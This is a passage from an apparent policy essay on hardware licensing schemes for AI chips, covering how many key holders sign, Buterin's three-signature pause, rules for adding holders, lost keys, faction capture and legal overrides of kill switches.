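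For licences that switch particular chips on or off, Aarne and Petrie suggest nearly the opposite rule. A signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of them refused. This protects owners well against political shutdowns. But a faction with no seats would need only one new seat to license whatever it likes, so the number of key holders matters more under this rule than under any other threshold.

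### Buterin's three signatures

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a way for the world to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI seems close to causing a catastrophe (Buterin, 2025, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*). Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that keeps running only if all three key holders, each a major international body, sign every week. At least one of them would have no military ties, and consumer hardware would be exempt.

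The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could not license one data centre and stop another. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes a description of this design as "all-or-nothing". Buterin thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and expects ordinary regulation to exempt them. Signatures that cover every device would make such exemptions much harder.

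It also removes much of the reward for seizing the keys, because a faction that controlled all three bodies still couldn't run its own chips while stopping its rivals'. The danger of adding bodies is instead that it could disable the pause. If the rule requires any three signatures and the list grows to six, the three newcomers can keep every chip running when the original three want to stop. All three newcomers could have military ties, since a condition on who is on the list doesn't determine who signs. To prevent this, the chip would have to require a non-military signature each week. If the rule instead requires every body on the list to sign, one newcomer could halt most of the world's AI hardware by refusing.

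Weekly signatures that don't depend on the device have another weakness. The three bodies could sign several hundred weeks' worth in one afternoon, and changing their minds later would then have no effect. To prevent this, each week's message would have to include something nobody could have known earlier. Buterin mentions an optional proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, and a recent, unpredictable entry from the same blockchain might work.

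### What a chip can check

States would worry less about being outvoted if the current rules could limit what future rules allow. Aarne and Petrie like this idea but think it would be hard to build. Nobody knows how to write "future rules must not favour particular states" precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

They see more promise in a ratchet, which would let the rules become more permissive but never stricter. Making a chip's updates optional is enough to create one, since owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But nobody could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger, or make owners fix a security flaw.

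Limits on the number of signers (n) and the threshold (m) may avoid this problem, because a chip can check them without assessing fairness. The chip would reject any signer list with more than nine names and any threshold below six. This idea is inferred from the designs, and Aarne and Petrie do not propose it. Comparing two whole numbers is easier than the signature checks and arithmetic that the secure module in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* already needs to enforce a quorum.

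If the limit were in ordinary firmware, six holders could remove it by signing a version without it. To prevent that, the manufacturer would have to put the limit in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite, as Petrie's design does with the public keys. If the founders chose the wrong number, they couldn't correct it until the next generation of chips.

A chip also can't detect who really controls a key. A faction could replace three independent holders with its own people while n stayed at nine, much as Hungary's government won the Monetary Council by filling vacancies. But a chip can count replacements by comparing the old list with the new one, and it could reject more than one changed name every six months. *Part II* of the series on flexible guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) already includes accurate timekeeping among its design goals. Under this limit, a faction of three would need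 the help of three independent holders for the first replacement, two for the second and one for the third, over at least a year. The holders it hadn't yet replaced would have time to notice.

None of this works with secret sharing, because the chip receives only one signature. With a licensing server, the count would happen inside the server's secure device, and *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* notes that practical attacks on such devices exist. A designer who wants the hardware to protect n should therefore have each chip keep its own signer list.

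### Four ways to write the rule

The table compares four rules for adding holders, all starting from 6-of-9 with a faction that controls three holders. The first three rules keep the threshold at six. The fourth sets it at two thirds of the holders and caps their number at twelve.

| Who can add holders | Seizure | Obstruction | Lost keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The faction can't win by adding holders | Any four can stop licences | The fourth loss stops the scheme |
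| Any six | The faction needs three others to help once | Any four can stop licences and additions, until the list grows | Six survivors can add new holders |
| Any eight, who must approve again after six months | The faction needs five others to help, twice | Any four can stop licences, and any two can stop additions | The second loss rules out additions, and the fourth stops the scheme |
| Any six, with a two-thirds threshold and a cap of twelve | The faction gets at most six of twelve votes and needs eight | One new ally gives the faction a veto | Six survivors can add up to three holders |

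The second rule is the weakest against seizure, and a scheme adopts it if its designers let the ordinary quorum update the list. Its convenience in replacing lost keys doesn't justify this weakness, because there are safer ways to replace them.

Freezing the number of key holders is the most secure option as long as the original holders keep their keys. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its key for good, the chance that fewer than six keys still work after five years is about 12 per cent. That is far too high for a system that runs the world's most important computers, so a frozen scheme needs some way to replace keys.

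Under the third rule, the higher quorum has to make it hard for the faction to add holders without letting a few lost keys prevent all additions. If adding a holder takes eight of nine signatures, the faction needs five of the six independent holders, but two lost keys make any addition impossible. With seven signatures, the scheme can lose two keys and still add holders, but the faction needs only four independents, and any three holders can block an addition. Seven is probably better if keys are hard to replace, and eight if they are easy to replace.

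The eight holders could get around the delay by signing both approvals on the first day and putting a later date on the second. To prevent this, the second approval has to include a random number that didn't exist on the first day, for the same reason that Petrie's licences do. An independent service could publish one number for everybody, which would save the holders from signing separately for each chip, but they would then have to trust the service too.

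The fourth rule protects well against seizure. Even a faction that starts with four of nine holders would reach only seven of twelve, one short of the eight votes it needs. But three allies need only one newcomer on their side to gain a veto, since four of ten holders can block a decision. Lost keys are also a problem, because the cap counts holders whose keys no longer work. If three of the nine holders lose their keys and the other six add three new holders, the list is full and meeting the threshold takes eight of the nine working keys.

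The third and fourth rules work better together. The higher quorum and the second approval make it hard to add anyone, and the two-thirds threshold limits the damage if the holders make a mistake. The scheme should also require at least six signatures. Otherwise someone could lower the threshold by removing holders from the list. With six holders, for example, two thirds is only four signatures.

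### Lost keys and new members

Holders die, go bankrupt or lose their keys, but replacing a key doesn't require increasing the number of holders. Because the chip's update procedure counts names rather than keys, a designer could let each holder register a spare key under the same name without gaining a second vote. If the holders were institutions rather than individuals, most deaths wouldn't require replacing a key.

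If a holder has gone for good, somebody else has to fill the seat. This is risky because if six holders can declare a seat empty and fill it, they can also replace a colleague who keeps refusing to sign. Filling a seat without the previous holder's signature should therefore be as hard as adding a new seat. Giving the missing holder several months to object would help, although a chip that works offline can't distinguish a blocked objection from no objection.

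The need to admit new states is harder to deal with. A country whose chips depend on other countries' signatures will want a say. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that a brief shutoff of leading US models increased Europe's desire for its own AI. If a scheme closed its membership to such countries, they might well build chips outside it.

But states can join the scheme without each getting a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states share one vote, which would keep n nearly constant. Founders who expect more members could also agree in advance on the eventual number of seats and how the threshold will rise with each one. A cap like the one on Canada's Senate would allow a few additions but rule out a sudden doubling.

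The speed of AI progress is a good argument for letting the ordinary quorum change the technical rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global pause on training runs above a set amount of computing, and proposes that regulators be able to revise that amount quickly, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's figures without a full vote in Parliament. The argument doesn't apply to the number of key holders, n, since better algorithms don't create a need for more of them.

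### A captured group

If a faction already holds six of the nine keys, freezing the number protects the faction, as it would on a captured court. But a key scheme can repair the group by letting terms expire instead of adding members. The signer list could lapse after, say, five years unless the states behind the scheme agree on a new one. The faction could not extend its own term, and nobody would gain the power to add holders in the meantime. Similarly, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) recommends writing a template for government-run AI projects that includes boards representing several groups, outside audits and sunset clauses. Governments will probably design such a project during a crisis, when they tend to use whatever plan is ready. The template could also fix the number of board seats and say who fills them.

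Expiry gives some power to states that refuse to agree, because if the chips stop when the list lapses, one state could hold out for concessions as the date approaches. A baseline ruleset would reduce that pressure by letting ordinary computing continue, which is a good reason to develop one despite the technical difficulty.

### When the law overrides the code

A government can order a manufacturer to change the signer list, or order the key holders on its territory to sign, even if the code was supposed to prevent this. Protecting the number of key holders, n, in hardware may therefore look like a waste of effort.

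The proposals of late 2026 make this a practical concern. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a shutdown can happen at many levels, from one chip to a whole data centre. At each level, somebody has technical control of the switch, and that person may not be the system's owner or developer. Some of the proposals would let government officials order these people to use it. Under the bipartisan bill that James reported on in July, companies could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Frazier (2026), writing with Lisa Klaassen in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

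An order to shut chips down is easy to obey, because the key holders only have to refuse to sign. An order to enlarge the group is harder to carry out if existing chips physically can't accept a tenth key holder, because the legislature would have to wait for new chips. This would only delay a determined government, but the delay would give other countries and the key holders time to respond, for instance by refusing to buy the new chips or leaving the agreement.

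The remaining protection has to come from law. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states write safeguards against abuse of the system into their national laws or even their constitutions. For n, this would bar states from ordering a manufacturer or a holder to change the signer list except through the agreed procedure. A country could still break its promise, but it would have to do so openly, and changing a constitutional rule would at least require more than an ordinary majority.

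The researchers who design these schemes have mostly left such rules to others. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into the rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical means of checking compliance, and they examine only the technical means. The number of key holders is a matter for the institution, but a chip may be able to enforce it, so lawyers and engineers could easily leave it to each other.

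Governments still have time to agree on n, m and the rule for changing them before anyone holds a key. Ansari finds that the hardware an international treaty would need most is also the least developed. He cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use.
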